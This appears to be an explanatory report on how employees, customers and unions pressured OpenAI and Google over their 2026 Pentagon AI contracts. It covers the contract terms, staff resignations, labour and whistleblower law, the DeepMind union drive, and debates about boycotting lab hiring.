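Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies, because that would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent analysis for the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he was not neutral. But OpenAI quoted the two surveillance terms as contract language and said only that the Pentagon had affirmed the exclusion, so it is unclear whether the exclusion is in the contract.

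The weapons clause stayed the same. It forbids the model to direct a weapon independently only where law or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. OpenAI has a stronger, technical protection if the model really does run only in the cloud, but even then the military could use the model to help people select targets.

Pressure very probably caused the amendment. OpenAI had just published a long defence of the original terms, but three days after signing it apologised and changed them. The concession may have made little difference to either side, however. OpenAI said the Pentagon already regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans to use the model for it. OpenAI kept the contract, and if its account is right, the Pentagon gave up nothing it had intended to do.

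Outsiders cannot confirm that the Pentagon is keeping to the new terms. On the morning of 3 March, Axios reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet formally signed the revision, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The government later released the version dated 27 February but blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. The same document provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands.

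Another dispute was over how often the model would refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document requiring OpenAI to supply models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February suggested that OpenAI had agreed to that version. OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase and that the final contract did not contain it.

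A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon has since denied that any active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase, but neither it nor OpenAI has released the final text. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a disinterested source, but the government caused the confusion over the document. At the least, the Pentagon wanted a model with fewer safeguards, and the public cannot check how many safeguards remain in the model it received.

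### Customers and a resignation

OpenAI faced a customer boycott as well as criticism from staff. The QuitGPT campaign asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It had begun weeks before the Pentagon deal, over a large political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the use of OpenAI's technology by American immigration authorities. The deal brought the campaign much more attention. The organisers claimed well over a million participants, but they counted people who had shared the campaign's messages as well as those who had cancelled.

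Reports of the boycott often cite a 295 per cent rise in uninstalls of the ChatGPT app. The figure comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, and means that almost four times as many people in the United States removed the app on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. The percentage does not show how many people removed the app, or how many of them were paying customers or later came back.

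The boycott seems to have had little effect on ChatGPT's total audience. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users on the day of the deal and gave the same figure at the end of March. That rounded worldwide total rules out a mass departure, but several million people could have left without changing it, particularly if others were joining. The boycott may still have frightened OpenAI's managers, who had to decide what to do on the Monday, when they could see the spike but not how long it would last.

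Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics, resigned on 7 March. She accepted that AI had a role in national security but thought OpenAI had approved the deal too hastily, without settling its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI had published the amended terms five days earlier, so her resignation could not have caused the amendment, though campaigners sometimes list it among the causes. Her departure added to the embarrassment, but there is no sign that it led to any further change.

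### Google's contract

Google's staff pressed the company well before it signed its Pentagon contract. In late February, about 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed an internal petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose a deal without limits. On 27 April, hundreds of AI researchers published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They warned that AI systems can "centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

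About 600 people had signed the letter when it appeared, and Google concluded the agreement within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The total later reached around 1,000, a quarter of the number who signed the letter against Project Maven in 2018, when Google had far fewer employees.

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google had not told its staff that it was negotiating or that it had signed, and some employees did not know about the letter. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

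The known terms give Google less control than OpenAI claims to have. According to the contract, Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and "should not be used for" them. Lawyers told Nolan that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, said OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance and Google's did not. Google would also have to remove any safeguards in the model that prevented a lawful use the government wanted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

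Bullock added that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so unpublished clauses might undermine its guarantees. The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google papers it obtained, but this is weak evidence because the government had not yet released Google's contract for classified networks. The lawyers' comparison is the best available, but it could change when more of the text is published.

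The Next Web explained that even strong wording would be hard to enforce, because classified networks are cut off from Google's own systems. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed the April letter, said managers had mostly responded by asking staff to trust them to sign good contracts.

### Alex Turner's attempt to stop the deal

Turner tried to influence the decision from inside Google and has described the attempt in unusual detail. In January, after federal agents shot dead Renée Good and Alex Pretti, he set out to get Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies, but he soon turned to the Pentagon negotiations.

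Turner did not expect a petition, a strike or even the resignation of 100 ordinary engineers to work. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement. He thought the company would be more afraid of losing a few people it could hardly replace, as the leverage model would also predict. He settled on Dean, who co-led Gemini and had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He avoided depending on a larger group of senior staff because he thought Pichai could break it up by offering some members bonuses to stay.

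The campaign had one apparent effect on the Pentagon. In March, Dean and other Google employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner had recruited eight of the 18 signatories from DeepMind and had also approached Dean. The New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that the brief had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. They remembered that the company had left Project Maven and feared it might pull out again. The 2018 protest therefore still affected Google's reputation as a supplier eight years later, even though Google had dropped its pledge on weapons.

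Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and a system for enforcing it. Dean, as chief scientist, would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud division. The body's members could delay a deal by up to ten days, and Google would have to tell its AI staff once a year about any cases in which managers overrode them. Experts in military and surveillance law commented on the draft.

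In mid-March Turner had lunch with Dean, who did not take up the idea of leading the review body. Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, on 1 April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who passed him on to members of their teams. The team members seemed enthusiastic but told him a response would take months. He reminded the policy staff that the Pentagon's deadline was 8 July and received no reply. Through March, senior managers had assured him that Google would not accept "all lawful use" terms, but Google had accepted them by the end of April.

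Turner left in June. He concluded that Dean had probably never threatened to resign, since the contract contained no binding limits. The inference is weak, because Dean may have made the threat without success or objected in some other way. Turner will not disclose what they discussed at lunch. Dean left Google in August. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge, but acknowledged that no public evidence connected the departure to the contract.

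Turner has a stake in how people judge his campaign, but he admits facts that weaken his case. He agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, and says that Google could then have walked away. He also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a separate drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Google's managers can cite that as evidence that their process sometimes works. Turner answers that the process depends on Google knowing what a contract is for, and that an "all lawful use" clause leaves the purpose to the customer.

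### The October resignations and Google's reply

Two more DeepMind researchers left over the military work in October. Andreas Kirsch, who had said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal, resigned early in the month. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings and that current models were not reliable enough, according to the Financial Express article *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

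Liguori followed after three years at the company. She had joined to work on sending power through electricity grids more efficiently, but began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped work the day after the April deal, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human". The BBC said that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

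A spokesperson replied that Google works with public bodies around the world and reviews such contracts through a consistent process that includes checking them against its AI principles. The spokesperson added that employees had channels for raising concerns and that Google did not allow retaliation. The company has also said that its military agreements include conditions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The wording does include these conditions, but the lawyers doubt that anyone could enforce them.

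Google had earlier told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military. Hassabis has argued that companies must work with governments for democratic values to prevail. Someone who accepts this could reasonably think Google would do more good by supplying the Pentagon than by leaving the work to less careful companies. The argument does not explain why Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI.

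By late November the resignations had led to no known change in the contract. The researchers resigned about six months after Google signed it, and they had not offered to stay in exchange for a particular concession. They may have been more interested in ending their own part in the work than in changing the contract.

### Why the results differed

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
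| Staff pressure | None known against its position | Joint letter, internal dissent, a senior resignation | Joint letter, petition to Dean, letter with about 1,000 names, resignations |
| Customer pressure | Exclusion by the Pentagon | QuitGPT | No comparable boycott |
| Publicity | Intense | Intense, after OpenAI announced the deal | Less, after Google kept quiet |
| When protest was strongest | Not applicable | Just after signing | Before signing, and again six months later |
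| Rivals that had already agreed | xAI at most | xAI at most | OpenAI and xAI |
| Result | Kept its limits and lost defence work | Signed, then tightened the surveillance terms | Signed without binding limits |

The number of staff who protested does not explain the results. More employees signed the joint letter at Google than at OpenAI, and Google's staff later wrote another of their own, yet they won less. Each signatory may have mattered more at OpenAI because it is a much smaller company, but OpenAI amended the contract too soon for resignations to have been the main cause.

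Timing does not fully explain the different outcomes either. Google's staff acted before the company signed, and failed. OpenAI ignored the joint letter before signing but improved its terms afterwards. Campaigners often assume that they must act before a company signs, because withdrawing from a contract is harder than refusing it. OpenAI's agreement may have been easier to reopen because both sides had finished it in a hurry. The Pentagon had also just expelled Anthropic and presumably wanted to keep OpenAI as the replacement, whereas by the time Google signed, the Pentagon had at least two other suppliers.

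Rivals' decisions may help explain why Google signed. If it had refused, the Pentagon could have used OpenAI's or xAI's models, so Google would have lost the business without preventing the work. But OpenAI's deal should have made it easier for Google to ask for limits, since OpenAI had requested the same terms for every lab. Either Google did not insist on those limits or the Pentagon would no longer grant them, and nothing published so far shows which.

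Customer pressure and publicity could each help explain the difference between OpenAI and Google, but the evidence cannot separate their effects. ChatGPT is OpenAI's main product, and users can switch to a competitor's app in minutes. Google earns most of its money from advertising and did not face a similar boycott. OpenAI also received far more press attention, partly because it signed on the day of Anthropic's exclusion, while Google stayed quiet and signed when the story was two months old. The news coverage drove the boycott, which then drew coverage of its own. If customers did influence OpenAI, the company was probably reacting to fear of what they might do next, because three days was too short to measure a lasting loss.

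Fear of the government may explain why OpenAI and Google did not refuse outright. Both had seen what happened to Anthropic, and Google had more at stake, including other government contracts and antitrust cases. Turner had warned his managers that these risks would make Google give in. But Anthropic refused under the most direct threat, so fear alone did not determine how the companies responded. OpenAI then obtained extra limits in the same week, which shows that a company could ask for better terms without being blacklisted. Google may also have wanted the work, as its memo implied. Its public conduct would look the same in either case, and only internal records or testimony could show which motive mattered more.

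The courts may still change how much other companies fear refusing the Pentagon. If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can lawfully exclude a lab for building its own limits into a model, and the lab's staff will have a harder time persuading managers to take that risk.

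## Dismissals, secrecy rules and unions

Employees who campaign against their company's contracts risk their jobs. Google and Microsoft have generally tolerated staff who signed letters and dismissed those who occupied offices or interrupted events. American and British laws protect employees more when they complain about their own pay or working conditions than when they object to a customer.

### Dismissals at Google and Microsoft

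Google's largest round of dismissals followed the sit-ins of 16 April 2024 against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Protesters stayed for hours in the New York office and in the California office of Thomas Kurian, head of Google's cloud business, until police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day, the number given in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). It dismissed about 20 more the following week, so other accounts give a total of about 50.

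Google said the protesters had taken over workspaces and physically prevented colleagues from working. The organisers replied that some of those dismissed had only stood nearby, but Google said it had confirmed that each person took part in the disruption. Former employees then complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, that Google had punished them for a peaceful protest about their working conditions.

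Microsoft ended the employment of at least seven protesters in 2025. Two had interrupted its anniversary celebration in April, and one of them had already given notice. A third had shouted during a speech in May by the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Four more lost their jobs in August after protests at the company's headquarters, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft cited serious breaches of its policies and said the August protests had created safety concerns. After the April interruption, it said that employees could raise concerns without disrupting the business. The campaigners answered that they had tried the approved channels without success.

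These dismissals removed some of the most active organisers. They may also have deterred colleagues from joining in, though nobody can count how many stayed silent out of fear.

### Limits on what staff may say

The 2018 protests at Google spread through internal mailing lists, message boards and weekly meetings where anyone could question the founders. In August 2019 Google issued guidelines that discouraged arguments about politics at work and gave managers more power to moderate discussions. That November it replaced the weekly meetings with monthly ones about the business, citing leaks and falling attendance.

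The mailing list closures that Laura Nolan described may help explain why some DeepMind staff never heard of the April 2026 letter against classified military work, but Google's size and the spread of remote working could also have made people harder to reach. The organisers of DeepMind's union drive were still able to email all its British staff in November 2026.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind's employment contracts also forbid employees ever to share negative opinions about the company, even after they leave. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, made the clause public. She said she had found no other leading lab with such a restrictive one, although OpenAI had used exit agreements with a similar effect until 2024. Steinhorn's article, which is sympathetic to the union, says DeepMind is now considering changing existing contracts.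 If it does, Liguori's resignation will have contributed to a concession that outsiders can check, because former employees can read their own contracts.

### What American law protects

American employers can dismiss most people for almost any reason, and the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private companies. The main exception for protesters is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which usually means two or more employees, unionized or not, acting together over pay, safety or other conditions of work. If a company dismisses employees for this, the National Labor Relations Board can order the company to rehire them and pay their lost wages, but cannot fine it.

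It is unclear whether US labor law protects employees who protest about a customer. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may pursue their interests as employees outside the workplace, for example by lobbying for a higher minimum wage, but that some causes are too remote from those interests to be protected. Staff who oppose a military contract can argue that what they have to build is one of their working conditions. The company can reply that managers choose the customers, and that employees' pay and duties would be the same whoever bought the product.

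It is unsettled whether US labour law protects employees who protest against their company's choice of customers. In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees, saying that they had broken its data security rules. Several had campaigned against work for US Customs and Border Protection. In 2020 the labour board's chief lawyer, whom President Trump had appointed, declined to pursue the claims of three of them. His successor under President Biden took up those claims in 2021, but the case ended without a ruling on whether the protest was protected.

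Even a protest about working conditions can lose legal protection because of its form. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Fansteel* that a company need not take back strikers who had seized its buildings. The ruling is a serious problem for employees dismissed after taking part in a sit-in, but less so for dismissed bystanders. Employees who refuse one task while still drawing their salary are also generally unprotected, because the board treats this as a partial strike. The Google walkout of 2018 had a much stronger claim to protection, since sexual harassment is plainly a working condition and the employees stopped work altogether.

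The Act also excludes supervisors, who have real authority to hire, discipline or direct others. Some senior researchers fall into that group, so the employees with the most leverage may have less legal protection than their colleagues.

### Trade disputes in Britain

British employees have somewhat more protection if they only sign a letter. An employer needs a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss anyone with at least two years' service, a threshold that falls to six months in January 2027. Dismissing someone for union membership or activities is automatically unfair from their first day in the job.

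Strikers usually break their employment contracts, so without legal protection the employer could sue the union that called the strike. Parliament has given unions immunity for action over a "trade dispute", which must relate wholly or mainly to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals, the allocation of work or union recognition. The union must also hold a ballot and give notice. Since February 2026 the notice period has been ten days instead of 14, and a successful vote has authorised action for 12 months instead of six, according to *Dziennikarze BBC poparli strajk w sporze o przymusowe zwolnienia*, a Polish article on a strike ballot at the BBC. Dismissing someone for joining a lawful official strike is automatically unfair.

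The closest precedent for a strike over military AI is a 1977 dispute at the BBC. A broadcasting union threatened to stop the satellite transmission of the FA Cup Final to South Africa because of apartheid. In *BBC v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute and blocked the action. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have been a trade dispute if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from work on broadcasts to South Africa, and the BBC had refused.

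A union at an AI lab could try the same approach by demanding a right to refuse military work instead of an end to military contracts. It might still lose, because Parliament has since tightened the definition of a trade dispute. Lord Cross also warned in a 1982 shipping case that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by insisting that the employer write its demand into employment contracts. A court would probably ask whether the staff really wanted the right to refuse or mainly wanted the lab to drop the customer.

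### Protection for whistleblowers

Some whistleblower laws now deal with AI specifically. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report the danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

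The protection is narrow. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on an ordinary product team would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Act also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it is poorly suited to someone worried about the Pentagon's lawful use of a model. It does not cover leaks to newspapers.

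The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Britain has no special law for AI staff. Its general law protects workers who reasonably believe that their report is in the public interest and shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. An employer can't use a confidentiality or non-disparagement clause to prevent such a report. Disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions. A moral objection to a lawful contract does not qualify for protection.

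### The Google DeepMind union drive

DeepMind's London staff have tried to form a recognised union to make their position more secure. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting. If they succeed, DeepMind will probably be the first leading AI lab with a recognised union.

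In early May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, two large British unions, asked Google to recognise them as the staff's representatives. The staff wanted an end to Israeli and American military use of Google's AI, a restored pledge on weapons and surveillance, an independent body to oversee ethics, and a right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

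Staff were also considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work expected to bring major improvements to products such as Gemini. One employee told The National that petitions with hundreds of signatures had been ignored and that managers had given "non-answers" at staff meetings.

In a vote held only among CWU members at DeepMind, 98 per cent of them supported asking for recognition. Several headlines wrongly announced that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise, but a vote among members shows little about what the rest of the staff want. Google told Fortune that there had been no vote to unionise.

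Google rejected the request on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, a state-funded conciliation service. The offer opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The unions had good reason to accept, because a union that refuses an employer's timely proposal to involve Acas can't apply for compulsory recognition, according to *Statutory Recognition*, the official guide to the process. CWU welcomed the offer in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) and expected a ballot in the coming months.

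The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that senior managers had left the talks to personnel staff who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said that it had acted in good faith from the start and had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who opposed one. Neither side has published a record of the meetings.

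On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. The application came two weeks after unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit. Google had already made an agreement under the new law with another union, Prospect. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) describes that agreement as a step towards seeking recognition from the company. Google has more than 7,000 staff in the UK, but the agreement does not cover DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, which relays a Guardian report. An existing recognition agreement with another union can block an application to the committee, but Prospect has obtained only access, so its agreement should not affect the DeepMind application.

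### How many staff, and when they might vote

Most reports say the unions want to represent about 1,000 people, but Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200. The difference may come from who is counted. Bot Mutiny describes the 1,000 as staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 as both the size of the London office and the number of people the union would represent. Staff numbers may also have grown since May.

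The tribunal will decide the "bargaining unit", the group of workers the union would represent, if the two sides cannot agree on it. It decided 13 such disputes in 2025–26 and accepted the union's proposal in nine, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Annual Report 2025-26*.

Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that staff would vote "soon", but she gave no date and the ballot was less settled than that suggests. The tribunal must first accept the application, which requires at least 10 per cent of the unit, or about 100 to 120 people, to be union members. It normally decides this within ten working days, which would have been in late November, but it can take longer. It must then decide who belongs to the unit and whether a ballot is necessary. If more than half of the unit are already union members, it can order recognition without a ballot.

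The recognition process can be slow. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the tribunal refused it more than a year later, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026).

Recent changes in the law have made a ballot easier to win. Unions no longer have to show beforehand that most workers are likely to support them, and they need only a majority of the votes cast, according to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Until April 2026, that majority also had to include at least 40 per cent of all workers in the unit. If 601 people voted in a unit of 1,200, a union would have needed 480 votes under the old rule but would need only 301 now. The organisers hope for a turnout of more than half, because a union that wins with few votes may struggle to persuade people to strike. If they lose, the unions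 cannot apply again for the same group for three years.

The process gives some protection against retaliation. If Google disputes the number of union members, a tribunal official compares Google's staff list with the unions' membership list and reports only the totals, so Google does not learn who has joined.

Google has referred to staff who oppose the union, but press coverage has mostly quoted supporters, so little is known about the opponents' reasons. Some may approve of military work or prefer to deal with managers themselves. A ballot at Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto series, shows that colleagues of active union members may not share their support. In November 2026 its British staff voted against union recognition by 75.3 to 24.7 per cent, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026).

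Rockstar had dismissed 31 union members a year earlier. Former staff say Rockstar was punishing them for union activity, while the company says they had made disparaging comments online. An employment tribunal has yet to rule. The dismissals may have frightened some voters, but the union's large defeat on a high turnout suggests that many staff did not want it.

### What Google would have to discuss

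Statutory recognition would require Google to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. If the two sides cannot agree on a procedure for the negotiations, the tribunal can impose a legally enforceable one, and Google would also have to consult the union about training. It would not have to accept the union's proposals.

Contracts with armed forces fall outside that duty. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported that business strategy and corporate governance are out of scope, and DeepMind makes the same argument, according to Steinhorn. The official guide supports the company's reading. The unions formally asked to bargain only on pay, hours and holidays, not on the demands that started the campaign. Google could agree to discuss those demands voluntarily, but it has given no sign that it will.

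The table applies these rules and the case law on strikes to the demands. No court has considered these demands, so the last column is an estimate of how a court might rule.

| Demand | Must Google bargain over it after statutory recognition? | Could it justify a lawful strike? |
|---|---|---|
| End use by Israel and the US military | No | Probably not |
| Restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance | No | Probably not |
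| Create an independent ethics body | No | Doubtful |
| Right to refuse work on moral grounds | No | Possibly, as a term of employment |
| Better pay, hours or holidays | Yes | Yes |

The right to refuse is therefore the most promising of the original demands. It would protect individual employees, but it could stop a project only if so many specialists refused at once that Google had trouble staffing it.

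A recognised union could also put pressure on Google even if the company had no legal duty to bargain over contracts. It would meet management regularly, and it could organise a strike over pay that more members joined because they were angry about military work. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini need constant maintenance and that their makers cannot afford strikes, though she added that a strike was not close. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) suggested that a union could embarrass Google but might also lead it to slow its investment in Britain. If Google moved research from London to offices without a union, the staff would lose leverage and the military work could continue elsewhere.

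## Urging people not to join a lab, and refusing to hire those who did

People who have not yet joined a lab can refuse to work for it without risking dismissal. A hiring boycott asks them to refuse, so its organisers have to reach them before they accept a job. Many potential recruits in the AI safety community look for work on the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and critics of the labs have spent several years trying to change what the board advertises.

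### The dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours once listed a wide range of lab jobs. Critics complained that these included IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic, though the charity described the jobs on its board as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. The charity removed one software engineering post and kept most of the rest, arguing that even a job outside safety could be the best next step for some readers.

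In July 2024 the forum post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) asked the charity and similar organisations to stop advertising all OpenAI jobs. Raemon accused OpenAI of manipulation, recklessness and neglect of safety, and thought the case against listing Anthropic was somewhat less clear. Several safety researchers had just left OpenAI, and the public had learned of the exit agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. Raemon accepted that a few well-informed people might still work there with a definite plan, but objected to a public board sending the company applicants who might know little about its record.

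The board's manager replied in the same discussion, agreeing with much of the criticism but refusing to remove all of OpenAI's listings. The manager argued that listing a job did not endorse the employer, and that even a reckless company should have good people guarding its models against theft. After the previous month's bad news, the board had limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety roles.

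The narrowing came before the proposal, so the proposal did not cause it. The proposal did win a smaller concession: the manager rewrote the warning that accompanied the OpenAI jobs. The manager also said it would count against listing a team if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year or changed its stated goal to put less weight on safety.

Much of the argument was about whether job descriptions could be trusted. Critics said that a company could call ordinary product work "alignment", the field's word for making AI systems do what people intend. The manager did not expect OpenAI's descriptions of its teams to be outright lies, but the critics answered that OpenAI had already broken more explicit promises. One participant suggested a list separate from the main job board, preferably on its own website, for jobs that might be useful at employers 80,000 Hours would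 not endorse, but the charity has relied on warnings instead.

Those warnings have become much harsher. The manager, Conor Barnes, has since described a general policy of not posting jobs that would advance AI capabilities at the leading labs. By March 2026, the *OpenAI* page on 80,000 Hours listed 30 roles in safety, policy and security, with a note that the charity did "not recommend almost any roles" at the company. The charity's *Anthropic* page listed 38 roles in November 2026. There the charity accused the leading companies as a group of "gambling with our future", and told readers to take a safety role only if they were confident in their case for its effect and had tested that case on other people.

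80,000 Hours has thus come close to the critics' opinion of the labs but still helps them recruit. Its choices also affect other job boards. The *Opportunities Board* takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and one other site, and in 2026 it listed an OpenAI research job on the safety of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

### The argument for a boycott

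The case for a hiring boycott rests on the claim that labs benefit from recruiting people in the AI safety community. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in 2024) supports this claim. Some safety and security roles require years of experience and detailed knowledge of the risks, and the labs' high salaries and fast hiring suggest that they are short of talent. Employing respected safety researchers also makes a lab look more responsible.

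A job board may contribute little to that gain, however, because OpenAI is so famous that few capable researchers need 80,000 Hours to tell them it is hiring. One critic opposed the listings for this reason, arguing that anyone who learned of OpenAI only from the board was unlikely to do important safety work there. But if the listings bring in few good recruits, OpenAI would lose few if they were removed. Removing them would mainly affect undecided applicants, who might otherwise take a listing as a sign of approval.

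The second step in the argument is that the lab loses something when recruits stay away. The usual objection is that the lab can replace them, but 80,000 Hours is not convinced, because it treats a job offer as evidence that the chosen candidate would do the work better than the runner-up. The loss may still be hard for managers to see. Everyone in the company knows why fifty employees resign together, but if fifty people never apply, managers see a slightly weaker pool of applicants and may blame the recruiters.

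Campaigners must also assume that the lab will change its conduct to avoid the loss, which requires a demand it could meet. The 2024 proposal found little that would convincingly restore OpenAI's good standing. A new safety team or another voluntary commitment would not be enough, because the company might do only the minimum. Altman's departure would count, but the proposal called it a non-starter. Clear admissions of fault from other senior leaders would help, if they also held Altman to account and explained what evidence would change their plans. This distrust was reasonable after several broken promises, but it left OpenAI's managers with almost no way to end the boycott.

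Some supporters would reply that they want to stop giving OpenAI free help, whether or not it reforms. The only measure of success for a boycott with that aim is how much talent it denies the lab.

### Whether worried people do more good inside

The last step is the most disputed, because a boycott that hurts a lab also keeps out people who might have made it safer. 80,000 Hours lists benefits of joining, including access to stronger models, more computing power and better information. It also suggests that one careful lab can influence others. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its safeguards to the abilities of its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones over the following year. Other defenders of joining say that engineers take the dangers more seriously if they eat lunch with someone who is worried, and that only an insider can blow the whistle.

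According to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, OpenAI employees recently raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained "meaningful clarifications and commitments". The piece does not describe those commitments, and it was written to persuade lab staff to use their influence, so the example needs independent support.

Opponents of joining reject nearly all of these benefits. A detailed 2025 case against ever working at a leading lab, addressed to software engineers, includes the claim that most safety work there enables or excuses building stronger models. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow instructions, and it ended up making chatbots marketable.

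Another argument in the same case is that a newcomer may be unable to sound the alarm. Labs reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, and a known whistleblower will probably not get a second chance. The right moment may never be obvious either, because danger could grow gradually, with no single event that would convince a politician. To steer the lab, a new employee would need to win influence, resist the lab's culture and then push the company to act against its commercial interests. Safety-minded people tried this at OpenAI, and many left.

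80,000 Hours accepts part of this. It warns that colleagues may change a recruit's mind through social pressure instead of good arguments, and that high pay makes some people stay longer than they think they should. It advises against most jobs in sales, communications and general research unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders.

The two sides disagree least about ordinary engineering jobs. A junior engineer speeds up development but gets little influence or access to secrets. The case for boycotting is weakest for security staff, because stopping a thief from copying a dangerous model is useful whatever the lab's motives are. Senior safety researchers fall in between, because their value depends on whether managers act on what they find, which an applicant can seldom judge from outside.

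A boycott could also reduce the share of a lab's staff who worry about catastrophe. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are seriously worried, and it hires another 500 in a year. If a fifth of the recruits are worried too, the share stays at 20 per cent. If every worried recruit stays away and the lab fills the posts with other people, the share falls to about 13 per cent, even though nobody has left. Fewer employees would then be likely to support a later petition or strike over safety, which the boycott's supporters hope would succeed.

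Supporters can answer that having a larger minority of worried employees at a lab has not always helped. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including many who worked on safety, sided with Altman against the board in 2023. But insiders have also given the public some of its most effective warnings. Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, before resigning in September 2026. His announcement had more than 170 million views by the time Understanding AI published *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* about a week later. Someone who had never worked at a lab could hardly have attracted that attention, though Coxon had also spent those three years helping to build the systems he warned about.

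The argument resumed that autumn when Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, criticised a position he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which holds that worried employees should quit even if rival labs carry on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised Alexander's reasoning in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander wants a global pause but does not expect one. Without one, he thinks, survival may depend on how many people inside the leading companies care about safety, and mass departures would reduce that number.

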